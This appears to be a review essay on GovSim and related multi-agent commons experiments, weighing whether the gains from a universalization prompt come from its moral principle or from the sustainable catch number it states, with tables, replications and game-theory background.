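| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | not tested |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
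| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | not tested |

The replication found the same overall pattern. Both Llama-2 models failed with or without the prompt, and GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o succeeded either way. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in late 2024, also succeeded without the prompt, and its agents caught almost the maximum. Across the eight models that both teams tested in the fishery, the prompt extended survival by an average of 4.6 months in the replication and 3.6 in the original. With so few runs, the difference is not strong evidence that the prompt works better than first reported.

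The effect is clearest with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. Without the prompt, its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run, taking 20 tons each. With the prompt, they caught exactly 120 tons each over the year in every run, the best possible result. Since Curvo and colleagues used the original code with a few repairs, this result is also good evidence that F was the per-person limit. Agents that took 20 tons in a month without the prompt would be unlikely to settle on exactly 10 a month with it if the number in the prompt had been 50.

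The replication has errors of its own. According to its text, the prompt made Qwen2.5-7B do worse and helped the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B last half the year, but its tables show that Qwen2.5-7B improved far more. Some of the reported catches are also impossible, though the survival times are not. Llama-2-13B's runs without the prompt ended after one month with an average gain of 32.7 tons, which would require five agents to take 163 tons from a lake that holds 100.

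Because the replication uses the original code, any mistake in that code could affect both studies. The replication also leaves out the pasture and the river, where the original gains were smaller and less consistent. Curvo and colleagues justify this partly by saying that the 2024 study tested universalization only in the fishery, although that study's appendix reports results for all three scenarios. The effect in the fishery is therefore well supported, but the only evidence for Llama-3-70B's odd failure in the pasture is still five runs by one team.

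In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) found further support in recent small models with open weights. The prompt again improved the groups' results, though Silverio and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the number in the prompt. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sustained the resource, which in 2024 had seemed to require the largest models.

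### Fish and trash

Curvo and colleagues also changed the story without using the universalization prompt. In the new version, five housemates have to take out trash that builds up every month, and the house becomes unlivable if they leave too much. The researchers designed this scenario to have the same mathematical structure as the fishery, but with a harmful resource instead of a valuable one.

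Without the universalization prompt, only 3 of the 11 models tested in both stories kept the lake going for 12 months in every run, but 8 kept the house livable. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B both went from 1 month in the lake story to 12 in the house story, although the prompt had not helped Llama-2-13B at all. With the prompt, 6 of the 11 models sustained the lake in every run, so changing the story helped at least as many models as telling them what would happen if everyone overfished. Translating the fishing instructions into Japanese barely changed survival times for the three models tested.

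Curvo and colleagues explain the result by loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. They also point out that people often share household chores, and that the agents sometimes discussed taking turns with the trash but never with the fish. But the reason may be simpler. A model that tends to answer "how much?" with a large number will overfish the lake but keep the house clean. Some models that succeeded with the trash may therefore have understood the shared problem no better than they did at the lake.

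## Is it the moral principle or the number in the prompt that helps?

The universalization prompt in GovSim mentions everyone acting alike, but it also gives agents a number, the safe catch. Either could explain why the resource lasts longer. The evidence so far favors the number, particularly for small models, but no experiment has cleanly separated the two.

### What the sentence contains

The sentence gives an agent the result of everyone overfishing, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. For a full lake, the result is that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than 10 tons. The agent therefore receives the idea of everyone acting alike, a forecast and a usable number, and any of these could change its catch. Simply adding another sentence about the fish stock could also change the catch, by suggesting that the prompt's writer cares about the stock.

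The agent is told what would happen if everyone took more than 10 tons, but it still has to decide from that how much it should take itself. If the other four take 5 tons each, it can take 30 without shrinking the stock, and the sentence doesn't rule that out. An agent that stays at 10 anyway may be universalizing. It may also be prudent, since its goal under the rules is a good long-run income and it can't see the others' catches in advance. Or it may be treating 10 as a recommendation.

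In one study, Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the harm threshold fixed while changing how many vacationers wanted the hook, so the threshold couldn't explain why people's verdicts differed. Piatti and colleagues compared agents given the whole sentence with agents given none of it, so every agent that got the principle also got the number.

Later descriptions of the experiment often omit this detail. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* describes the prompt as getting models to ask the Kantian question "What if everybody does that?", and Curvo and colleagues explain the principle in similar words. A reader could easily conclude that asking a model this question makes it fish sustainably, which the 2024 experiment didn't test.

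### Prompts with and without numbers

Silverio and colleagues examined this question by running GovSim with recent small models, including Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on the output of a large reasoning model). They concluded that the prompt's benefit came primarily from the numerical instructions, not the principle of universalization. They then tried prompts based on a broader set of social reasoning frameworks, and those with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

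This is the most direct evidence available, and it makes it hard to attribute most of the gain reported in 2024 to the moral principle. But the numerical instruction is also more specific than the abstract ethical appeal. Telling an agent to stay below 10 tons specifies what to do, while telling it to be fair leaves it to work out what fairness requires at this lake. A prompt can also be specific without giving the limit, for example by telling the agent to calculate what would be left if all five took the same amount. Small models are also the most likely to need a ready-made answer, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

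Another replication suggests that the effect does depend on the model. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction, as well as a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy. Older models benefited significantly from explicit boundary conditions, while newer models coped better when the constraints were only implicit.

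Together, the two replications suggest that the number helps by replacing a calculation that some models can't do or don't think to do. If so, the principle and the number may help different agents. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does little for an agent that can't find the limit, because it will probably get the answer wrong, but the question may be enough to prompt an agent that can find the limit to do so.

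Piatti and colleagues' tests of individual skills fit this account. In one, they told each model to assume that all the fishermen would catch the same amount and asked it to calculate the limit. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer in the simulation, and test scores accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in survival time (R² = 0.76). But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't prove that this calculation caused the longer survival.

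Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested a method other than universalization in GovSim. Each agent first works out whether the group must divide a resource or act on it together, and then takes the part that fits its role. The total gain was 400 with this method, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another's behavior. Since agents had the same information under both methods, this suggests that better reasoning alone can improve the results.

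### When the prompt makes agents take more

The best evidence in the original results that the number helps comes from agents that were already fishing sustainably. The prompt raised each GPT-4o agent's yearly catch from 71 tons to 117, or from about 6 tons a month to nearly 10.

These agents seem to have learned from the prompt that they were being more careful than necessary, since an appeal for restraint should have left them at 6 tons or pushed them lower. GPT-4-turbo's agents also increased their catch, from 109 tons each to the maximum of 120. Piatti and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4-turbo tended to argue for catches below the per-person limit, so here too the prompt seems to have corrected excessive caution.

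But universalization doesn't always call for restraint. In the psychologists' formula, an act is acceptable if it would do no harm when everyone felt free to do it. An agent applying the principle correctly would conclude that it may take 10 tons, because the lake would be full again next month if everyone did. The larger catches are strong evidence against the idea that the prompt made agents more restrained. They are weaker evidence against universalization itself, since agents could in principle have reached 10 by considering what would happen if everyone took that much, though they didn't need to because the number was in the prompt.

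Some other groups survived with the prompt but caught much less than 120 tons per agent. Llama-3-70B's agents averaged 79 tons each in the fishery, which could reflect moral caution or following the number too closely. If the agents overfish early and the stock falls to 66 tons, the monthly limit falls to 6.6 tons per person. Agents that then catch exactly the limit will each take about 79 tons in 12 months, and the stock will never recover. Monthly catches would be needed to distinguish these explanations, since both could produce the same yearly average.

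A number had a similar effect in a game about giving instead of taking. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe might destroy everything the agents had kept. An equal share of the target was 20 units per agent, and the standard prompt hinted at this equal split twice. In one version of the prompt, the researchers deleted the hints. In another, they kept the hints but replaced moral or dramatic wording such as "must" and "disaster" with plainer language. The table shows the average contribution per agent across games with a low and a high risk of catastrophe.

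| Model | Standard prompt | Without equal-split hints | With neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 40.0 | 39.7 |

Without the hints, no model gave less, Qwen3-235B nearly doubled its contributions, and Grok 4.20 gave away everything it had. The hints had kept Qwen3-235B from sacrificing needlessly, much as the stated limit did for GPT-4o at the lake. The neutral wording hardly affected any model except Grok 4.20, which gave more.

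Moral language might still help in a fishery. Most of these models already contributed about an equal share, so moral wording had little to improve. The prompt also still included the target of 120, which an agent could divide by six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept contributing exactly 20 units, which it could have calculated this way.

### What counts in favor of the original explanation

Piatti and colleagues hypothesized that the prompt makes agents more likely to consider the long-term consequences of collective action. They did not propose that it makes agents more virtuous. In their example, a naive agent thinks "I should take as many fish as I can" until it considers everyone doing the same, and then realizes that the lake would collapse.

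A number could also make the idea of everyone overfishing concrete enough to affect a decision. An agent about to catch 20 tons can ignore a general warning about overfishing, but it can hardly miss that 20 is twice the stated 10. If so, Silverio and colleagues' finding is less damaging than it first appears. But the 2024 results would look much the same if agents had ignored "everyone" and just used the number as a limit. To support the salience explanation, researchers would have to show that agents do better when the prompt gives the number with its collective consequence than when it gives the number alone.

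The failures in the pasture scenario, such as Llama-3-70B's, show that information isn't always enough. But they aren't evidence that the moral principle helps more than the number, because the shepherds had both.

Models can also have the right information and not act on it. During some of their games, Huynh and colleagues asked models, in separate calls, whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk of catastrophe, but their contributions hardly changed. Risk aversion could explain some of this, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that an agent that knows the sustainable limit will respect it. Asking what would happen if everyone exceeded the limit might be one way to connect it to the agent's choice.

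### Following a bad number

If the number works by informing agents, a careful agent should reject a number that makes no sense. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested something close to this with seven models. In one of its games, four players each take 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource, once, without seeing what the others do. The group does best when each player takes 11 or 12. If they take more than 92 in total, the resource collapses.

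The researchers added a line with a pre-filled choice, such as 26, and told the model that it could choose something else. They measured how much more likely the model was to pick that value than when the prompt had no such line. Averaged across models, the likelihood rose for all six values they tried, including 26, which fits no sensible strategy and would destroy the resource if all four players chose it.

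So some of a number's influence may be unrelated to the information it gives about the resource. But the models followed some numbers more than others, and the strongest pull was toward 18, roughly what a selfish player should take if everyone else does the same. Wording the prompt as "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the effect, while "The system suggests" strengthened it. The same model could follow a number closely under one wording and nearly ignore it under another.

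The comparison with GovSim is imperfect. These models had to answer immediately, without explaining their choice, while GovSim agents think step by step before they fish, which gives them a chance to notice a bad number. The GovSim sentence also describes a consequence, while a pre-filled choice comes with no reason. Still, the result means that a better catch after seeing "10 tons" doesn't prove that an agent has understood why 10 is safe.

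### An experiment that would separate the parts

Silverio and colleagues compared numerical with abstract guidance, and van Erven and colleagues varied how abstract the universalization prompt was. A full test would compare the following additions to the prompt in the same fishery, along with a prompt that adds nothing. The examples assume a full lake.

| Added text | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
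| Neutral sentence | "Given the current situation, the weather at the lake will probably stay mild and dry all next month." | Whether any extra sentence changes the catch |
| Bare question | "What would happen if everyone caught as much as you plan to catch?" | The principle without an answer |
| Question with calculation | "Calculate how much fish the lake would hold next month if all five of you caught that amount." | The principle when the agent has to work out the answer |
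| Number alone | "You can sustainably catch up to 10 tons this month." | The limit without "everyone" |
| Original sentence | The stock will shrink if everyone catches more than 10 tons. | The principle, forecast and number together |
| Wrong number | The original sentence with 6 or 14 in place of 10 | Whether agents check the number |

The neutral sentence is as long as GovSim's original fishing sentence, so length can't explain a difference between them. If the principle helps by itself, agents should fish more sustainably after the bare question than after the weather forecast. If their main problem is arithmetic, the calculation prompt should help only agents that calculate correctly, while the number alone should work about as well as the original sentence. If the original sentence works better than the number alone, that would suggest that stating the collective consequence also helps,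 as Piatti and colleagues proposed.

The number's effect is hard to isolate completely. A limit of 10 tons makes sense only because four other people are fishing, and a capable agent may realize this even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Montero-Porras and colleagues' results show that "You can catch up to 10 tons" may also have a different effect from "The system suggests 10 tons", so the experiment would need several wordings of each addition.

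The two wrong numbers test different things. With 14, the original sentence is still true, because the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than 14 tons. It misleads only an agent that assumes 14 is safe. An agent that does the calculation will see that five catches of 14 leave 30 tons, which grow back to just 60, and will take 10 instead. If agents assume the stated limit is safe and catch that much, and the software keeps overstating it by 40%, the stock will shrink by 40% a month and collapse in about half a year.

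When the number in the prompt is 6, the sentence is false, because everyone could take 7 tons and the lake would still refill. Agents that trust the sentence will keep the fish alive all year but catch only 72 tons each instead of 120. Judged by survival time alone, this would look like a complete success, so the experiment has to measure catches as well.

Researchers could start with single decisions instead of whole simulated years. In GovSim's first month, the agents haven't talked yet, so each catch shows how one agent responds to the prompt. They should vary the stock, the number of fishermen and how fast the fish reproduce, so that an agent can't succeed by always answering 10 or by remembering GovSim from its training data. With 150 such variations and seven versions of the prompt (including the one that adds nothing), testing a model once on each combination would take 1,050 decisions.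 A second version of the wrong number would add another 150.

Full 12-month runs would then show whether the effects last once agents can talk and see each other's catches. A group given the question without the number might overfish in January and then agree on a limit in the chat. A group given only the number might start well but be unable to answer an agent that asks why it shouldn't take 12 tons if the others are taking 8.

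## Can newer models find the sustainable limit without being told?

Some of the models that emptied the lake in 2024 could already calculate the sustainable limit when asked. Several newer models keep the lake stocked without being told the limit, but a model that succeeds under one set of rules can fail under another.

### Four tests outside the simulation

Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 problems each. Every problem described the simulation's rules and a current stock of 10 to 100 units. The table paraphrases the fishery questions and shows how closely the scores fit survival time, averaged over the three scenarios. R² is the share of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line fit to the scores.

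| Test | Question | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | How much fish will there be next month if each fisherman catches this amount? | 0.69 |
| Own catch | How much would you catch this month? | 0.92 |
| Equal catch | If all catch the same amount, what is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 |
| Open | What is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.82 |

In the equal-catch test, the model has to universalize by itself, by supposing that everyone catches the same amount and working out how much each can catch before the stock shrinks. With 60 tons in the lake, the answer is 6 tons each. The universalization prompt gives agents this answer. The test does not cover the moral step, because a model can get the number right without treating it as a reason to catch less.

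The open test only removes the sentence about equal catches, and the correct answer stays the same. Without that sentence, one fisherman could take 30 of the 60 tons if the other four caught nothing. Piatti and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a model forms beliefs about the other agents, but a model passes by assuming equal shares, whether or not it has considered what the others are likely to do. Some models assumed this only when the question stated it. In the fishery, GPT-3.5 scored 61% with the sentence and 1% without it.

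The own-catch test fits survival best, which is unsurprising because it largely measures the behavior it is supposed to explain. Every agent chooses its catch alone in the first month, and most of the groups that failed did so in that month.

### Models that knew the limit and exceeded it

The fishery scores of six models show how far apart calculating and choosing can be.

| Model | Equal catch | Open | Own catch | Months survived |
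|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 9% | 3% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 76% | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 94% | 66% | 45% | 6.6 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 98% | 71% | 35% | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 53% | 12 |

Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Opus were about equally good at calculating the limit, but the Llama group's lake lasted one month and the Opus group's nearly ten. They differed mainly in how much they chose to catch. At the river, Opus had the same trouble that Llama had at the lake. It calculated the limit correctly in every equal-catch problem but chose a sustainable output in only 10% of cases, and it never got past the first month.

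These scores also suggest that the universalization prompt helped different models in different ways. It kept the fisheries of both Claude-3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B going for 12 months. Haiku rarely found the limit, so the prompt probably supplied a number that it couldn't work out. Llama-3-70B found the limit in every equal-catch problem and in 76% of the open ones, so the prompt probably helped mainly by getting its agents to use the limit when they decided how much to catch.

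None of the four correlations shows that a skill makes groups last longer, since strong models tend to be better at most things. Only five of the 13 models in the main results averaged more than two months, so those five largely determine the slope of each line. To test whether a skill is the cause, researchers would have to change the skill while keeping the model the same, for example by making agents do the equal-catch calculation before every catch.

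Some of the scores are also odd. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B solved every equal-catch problem but only 16% of the simpler stock problems. In the river scenario, the stock question is how polluted the water will be, but the published formula for the correct answer gives the amount of clean water. If the researchers scored answers by that formula, a model that correctly answered the question as written would have been marked wrong. This might be why GPT-3.5 scored 91% on the stock test in the pasture scenario but 6% in the river scenario.

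### Reasoning models and mixed groups

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so one would expect them to notice the limit more often. In their 2025 replication, van Erven and colleagues largely reproduced the 2024 results, including the advantage of large models, and then tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of R1. The new models did better than their baseline counterparts but needed more computing. Models with reasoning-oriented training also outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Working through the problem may therefore partly compensate for a model's smaller size.

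An agent can also learn the limit from another agent. DeepSeek-V3 sustains the fishery unaided, while GPT-4o-mini empties the lake in the first month. Curvo and colleagues put four DeepSeek-V3 agents in a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent, and the lake lasted 12 months in every run. In one conversation, the GPT-4o-mini agent has just caught 20 tons. Without having been prompted to universalize, a DeepSeek-V3 agent warns that they will deplete the lake if they all start increasing their catches, and proposes 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent agrees to this if everyone else does the same.

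This worked only when few agents needed persuading. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted the year in one run out of three, and with three agents it never lasted beyond the first month. The agents make their first catch before their first discussion, so a good argument can come too late. The mix of models also matters. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, although groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents last all year.

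### Unaided results from 2026

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight newer models. The lake works as in GovSim, except that each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings don't cover that. Five agents therefore need 35 tons a month, well below the limit of 50. The table covers the five runs per model in which agents could talk but couldn't make binding rules. The last two columns give the group's catch as a percentage of the sustainable maximum and the average number of agents left at the end, counting zero for runs that ended early.

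| Model | Months survived | Runs lasting 12 months | Catch | Agents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6 | 0% | 22% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 8.4 | 60% | 56% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 10.0 | 80% | 61% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0 | 60% | 92% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 11.8 | 80% | 87% | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.0 | 100% | 88% | 4.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 100% | 59% | 1.6 |
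| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.0 | 100% | 70% | 5.0 |

Three of the eight models kept the lake going in every run, compared with two of fifteen in the 2024 fishery. However, a group can keep the lake going without finding the limit. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught exactly 70% of the maximum in every run and shared it equally, which gave each agent 84 tons over the year. An agent needs at least 7 tons a month, so each almost certainly caught exactly that amount every month. The agents seem to have adopted the minimum stated in the rules and left 3 tons each in the lake every month, though they may have seen no use for more.

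Mistral Large 3 was also too cautious, with worse results. Its groups never exceeded the limit, but most of their agents dropped out, so those agents must have fallen short of 7 tons even though the lake could have supplied them. Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded the limit every month, although the same model contributed almost exactly an equal share in Huynh and colleagues' game about avoiding a catastrophe.

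Most of these models are small or about a year old, and Rehm ran them here without extended reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

A newer model's results also depend on which of the three original GovSim stories it is given, much as the 2024 models' results did. Yuan and colleagues ran each story 50 times with a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without a group chat or a universalization prompt. When agents simply reasoned about the situation and acted, the fishery lasted 5.6 months on average, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4.

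Their experiment also shows more reliably than a correlation whether thinking about the other agents helps, because they changed the method and kept the model the same. When agents predicted the others' next moves before choosing their own, the resource lasted 32% of the year on average, compared with 27% for plain reasoning. With two more elaborate ways of modeling the others, it lasted 16% and 47%. Prediction can backfire because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own share first. Universalization doesn't have this problem, since the agent imagines the others doing whatever it does itself.

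GovSim's limit is also unusually easy to find, because it is always half the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that share an energy supply and harm themselves by overusing it. It draws instead on a standard fishery model, in which the largest sustainable harvest comes when the stock is at half the lake's capacity. In such a model, a stock of S tons might grow by S × (1 − S/100) each month. A full lake of 100 tons doesn't grow, so any catch leaves it a little emptier the next month, and agents that refused to let the stock shrink would never start fishing. In the long run, the group does best by letting the stock fall to 50 tons and then catching 25 tons a month. Agents that took half the stock every month, which is safe in GovSim, would gradually empty this lake.

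### The same arithmetic in different words

Most of the models that failed at the lake did much better with Curvo and colleagues' household trash, perhaps because they tend to answer with large numbers, which helps when the task is to remove trash. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, usually gave small numbers, and its results also fit this explanation. At the lake, only 17% of its agents' catches exceeded the per-person limit, but a few very large ones depleted the fish. In the house, its agents apparently removed no trash, and the house became unlivable at once.

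Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. They told the model that it was a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, and wrote these instructions as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only the layout shifted the model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another leading model's rate by only 1 point. A model might therefore keep the lake stocked under one description and empty it under another with the same meaning, and researchers need to try several versions to find out which models are this sensitive.

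### When better reasoning favors taking

Thinking further ahead usually gives even a selfish fisherman at the lake a reason to catch less, but in other games, careful reasoning leads a selfish player to contribute nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one such game, a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds.

Each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven agents share one pot, each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, while the group gains 0.6. Before contributing, the agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Agents in the group with sanctions receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. If nobody in that group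 spends tokens on sanctions, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes. Agents see each other's past choices but can't talk.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
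| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. The average contribution was 18.3 in an earlier experiment with people, on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design. The models' explanations fit their choices. For example, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff" in a group without sanctions.

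These results don't fully support the paper's title. OpenAI's o1-mini differs from Llama-3.3-70B in developer, size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The closest thing to a controlled test is o3-mini, which the researchers ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, but this is also weak evidence because the high setting had only one run and its contributions varied widely. The study does show that some models that reason well free-ride heavily, so skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation.

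The finding is compatible with the success of reasoning models in GovSim. An agent that limits its catch at the lake can make up the loss within the year. But an agent that puts a token in the pot never gets its full value back unless the contribution changes what the others do, for instance by earning a reward, and there are no rewards in the group without sanctions.

Preliminary work on a simulated grassland suggests that newer models can also fail to sustain a shared resource. In *MASTOC-LLM*, Tuoti (2026) had three agents keep cows on common land and decide each turn whether to add cows, remove some or leave the herd unchanged. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Tuoti reports four recurring patterns of collapse, called Cooperative Paralysis, Defection Cascade, Overshoot-Panic and Hybrid Architecture Failure. How soon they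 began depended on how much the agents remembered, whether they could send messages, and how developers had trained the model to behave. Tuoti gives no collapse rates, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, did better than the others. The setup also differs from GovSim's pasture, where shepherds choose afresh each month how many flocks to bring. On Tuoti's grassland, a cow stays until its owner removes it, so an early mistake keeps depleting the grass.

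### Keeping to a known limit

A model can respect a limit in one role and ignore it in another. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120, which doubles after each round up to that maximum. The sustainable limit is $60 a round, or $15 each. When all four had equal power, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o made the pool last 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40% of its runs. Agents also earned a share of whatever they left in the pool, so they lost less by holding back than agents in GovSim do. Borah then made one agent a king who chose last, saw what the others had taken and could take everything that remained. The limit was unchanged, but with GPT-5 in all four roles, no run lasted 12 rounds, and the average was 3.8. GPT-4o still succeeded in every run.

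Rules can help agents that don't restrain themselves. In another version of Rehm's fishery, agents could propose and vote on laws, such as catch limits, and the software enforced those that passed. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups lasted the year in four of five runs, up from none. Across the eight models, the share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (P = 0.211). A universalization prompt is weaker than an enforced catch limit because it can give an agent a reason to stop at 10 tons but can't prevent it from taking more.

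The number in the prompt is of little use to a model that can calculate the limit and aims to preserve the lake, except to correct excessive caution. The question "what if everyone did that?" could matter more in the public goods game, where the arithmetic is easy but self-interest discourages contributing. Van Leeuwen and Alger's formula, extended from two players to seven, gives a rough idea of how much weight (κ) an agent would have to give to the outcome in which everyone does the same. Without sanctions, and with everyone in one group, contributing another token costs an agent about 0.77 tokens if the others don't change what they do. If all seven contribute another token, each gains 0.6. Contributing is then worthwhile only for an agent with a κ of at least 0.56, and the median among van Leeuwen and Alger's human players was 0.10. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't test whether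 a universalization prompt would raise that weight in a model such as o1-mini.

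## When does acting as if everyone did the same go wrong?

A universalizing agent chooses what would work if the whole group chose the same. In GovSim this is safe when all five agents do it and the lake is full. But if one agent keeps taking more than its share, the fish can run out even if the other four stay within theirs every month. Even when everyone cooperates, equal shares can be wasteful if the stock is low and harsh if some agents need more than others. In some problems, the group does badly because everyone acts alike.

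### One agent that keeps taking more

Suppose four of five agents each take an equal share of the current sustainable limit, a tenth of the stock, while the fifth takes 20 tons every month.

| Month | Stock at the start | Each of the four takes | The fifth takes | Left before regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 56 | 5.6 | 20 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 27 | 2.7 | about 16 | 0 |

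By the time the lake is empty, each of the four has caught about 26 tons and the fifth about 76. If the fifth had also kept to a tenth of the stock, each of the five would have caught 120 tons over the year. So free riding benefits the fifth only if the later months don't matter to it, perhaps because it can move to another lake.

The four could save the fish by adjusting to the fifth's catch. If they subtract its 20 tons from the limit of 50, they can take 7.5 tons each and the stock stays at 100. Over the year, each of them catches 90 tons and the fifth catches 240. The fifth can exploit the four because this is still far better for them than losing the fish. If the fifth raised its catch to 40 tons, the four could save the fish again by cutting their catch to 2.5 tons each, and they would still catch more over the year than if they had insisted on equal shares.

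The lake would be fine if all five took 10 tons and also if all five took 7.5, so asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't determine which plan the four should follow. The sentence in GovSim's universalization prompt doesn't determine it either, because the number it gives doesn't depend on what the other agents are likely to take.

A plan to take 10 tons as long as everyone else does, and otherwise take 20, also passes the test. The lake would stay full if everyone followed it, and the plan gives the fifth agent a reason to stop. Agents could carry it out because GovSim announces every catch. But if the fifth agent doesn't stop, the other four must either back down or empty the lake themselves.

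### Why universalizing works among similar people

The economist John Roemer has built a theory of cooperation on a similar question. In *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010), people each choose how much to contribute, and their choices form a Kantian equilibrium if nobody would like everyone to change their contributions by the same factor. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in economics, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

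Suppose two boats share a small bay, and a boat catches 12 tons per day of fishing, minus one ton for every day that either boat fishes that season. In the Nash equilibrium, each boat fishes for 4 days, or 8 days in total, so each catches 4 tons a day and brings home 16 tons. If each skipper instead asks how long both boats should fish, each boat fishes for 3 days, catches 6 tons a day and brings home 18 tons.

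Roemer proves that Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Nash equilibria often lack this property, and Roemer (2018) gives fishers exploiting a common stock as a typical example. In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2015) shows that in simple models of a congested common resource, people do better under Kantian equilibria than when each person optimizes alone.

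An efficient outcome can still be unequal. If one boat fishes for 5 days and the other for 1, they catch 30 and 6 tons. This is also a Kantian equilibrium, because neither skipper would want both boats to increase or reduce their fishing by the same proportion. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) describes Roemer's equilibrium as dependent on the status quo, so boats that start out unequal may stay that way.

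The efficient outcome is also easy to exploit. If one boat fishes for 4 days while the other keeps to 3, the first catches 20 tons and the second 15.

### When universalizers can survive competition

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied whether people who universalize can survive among people who exploit them. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), they consider people who are only partly Kantian and give a weight κ to the question "what if the other person did the same?" In later work at Tilburg, van Leeuwen and Alger estimated this weight.

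Suppose that skippers who catch more have more successors and nobody can see how another skipper thinks. If boats meet at random, full Kantians lose out, because a rare boat that fishes for 4 days when the others fish for 3 catches 20 tons instead of 18.

The result changes if boats tend to meet others of their own kind. Let σ (sigma) be the chance that a rare type meets its own kind because of this tendency. Its average catch is then:

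(1 − σ) × (catch against the usual type) + σ × (catch against its own kind)

This has the same form as the value a partly Kantian skipper maximizes, with σ in place of κ. A skipper whose κ equals σ therefore already makes the choice that would be best for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can do better.

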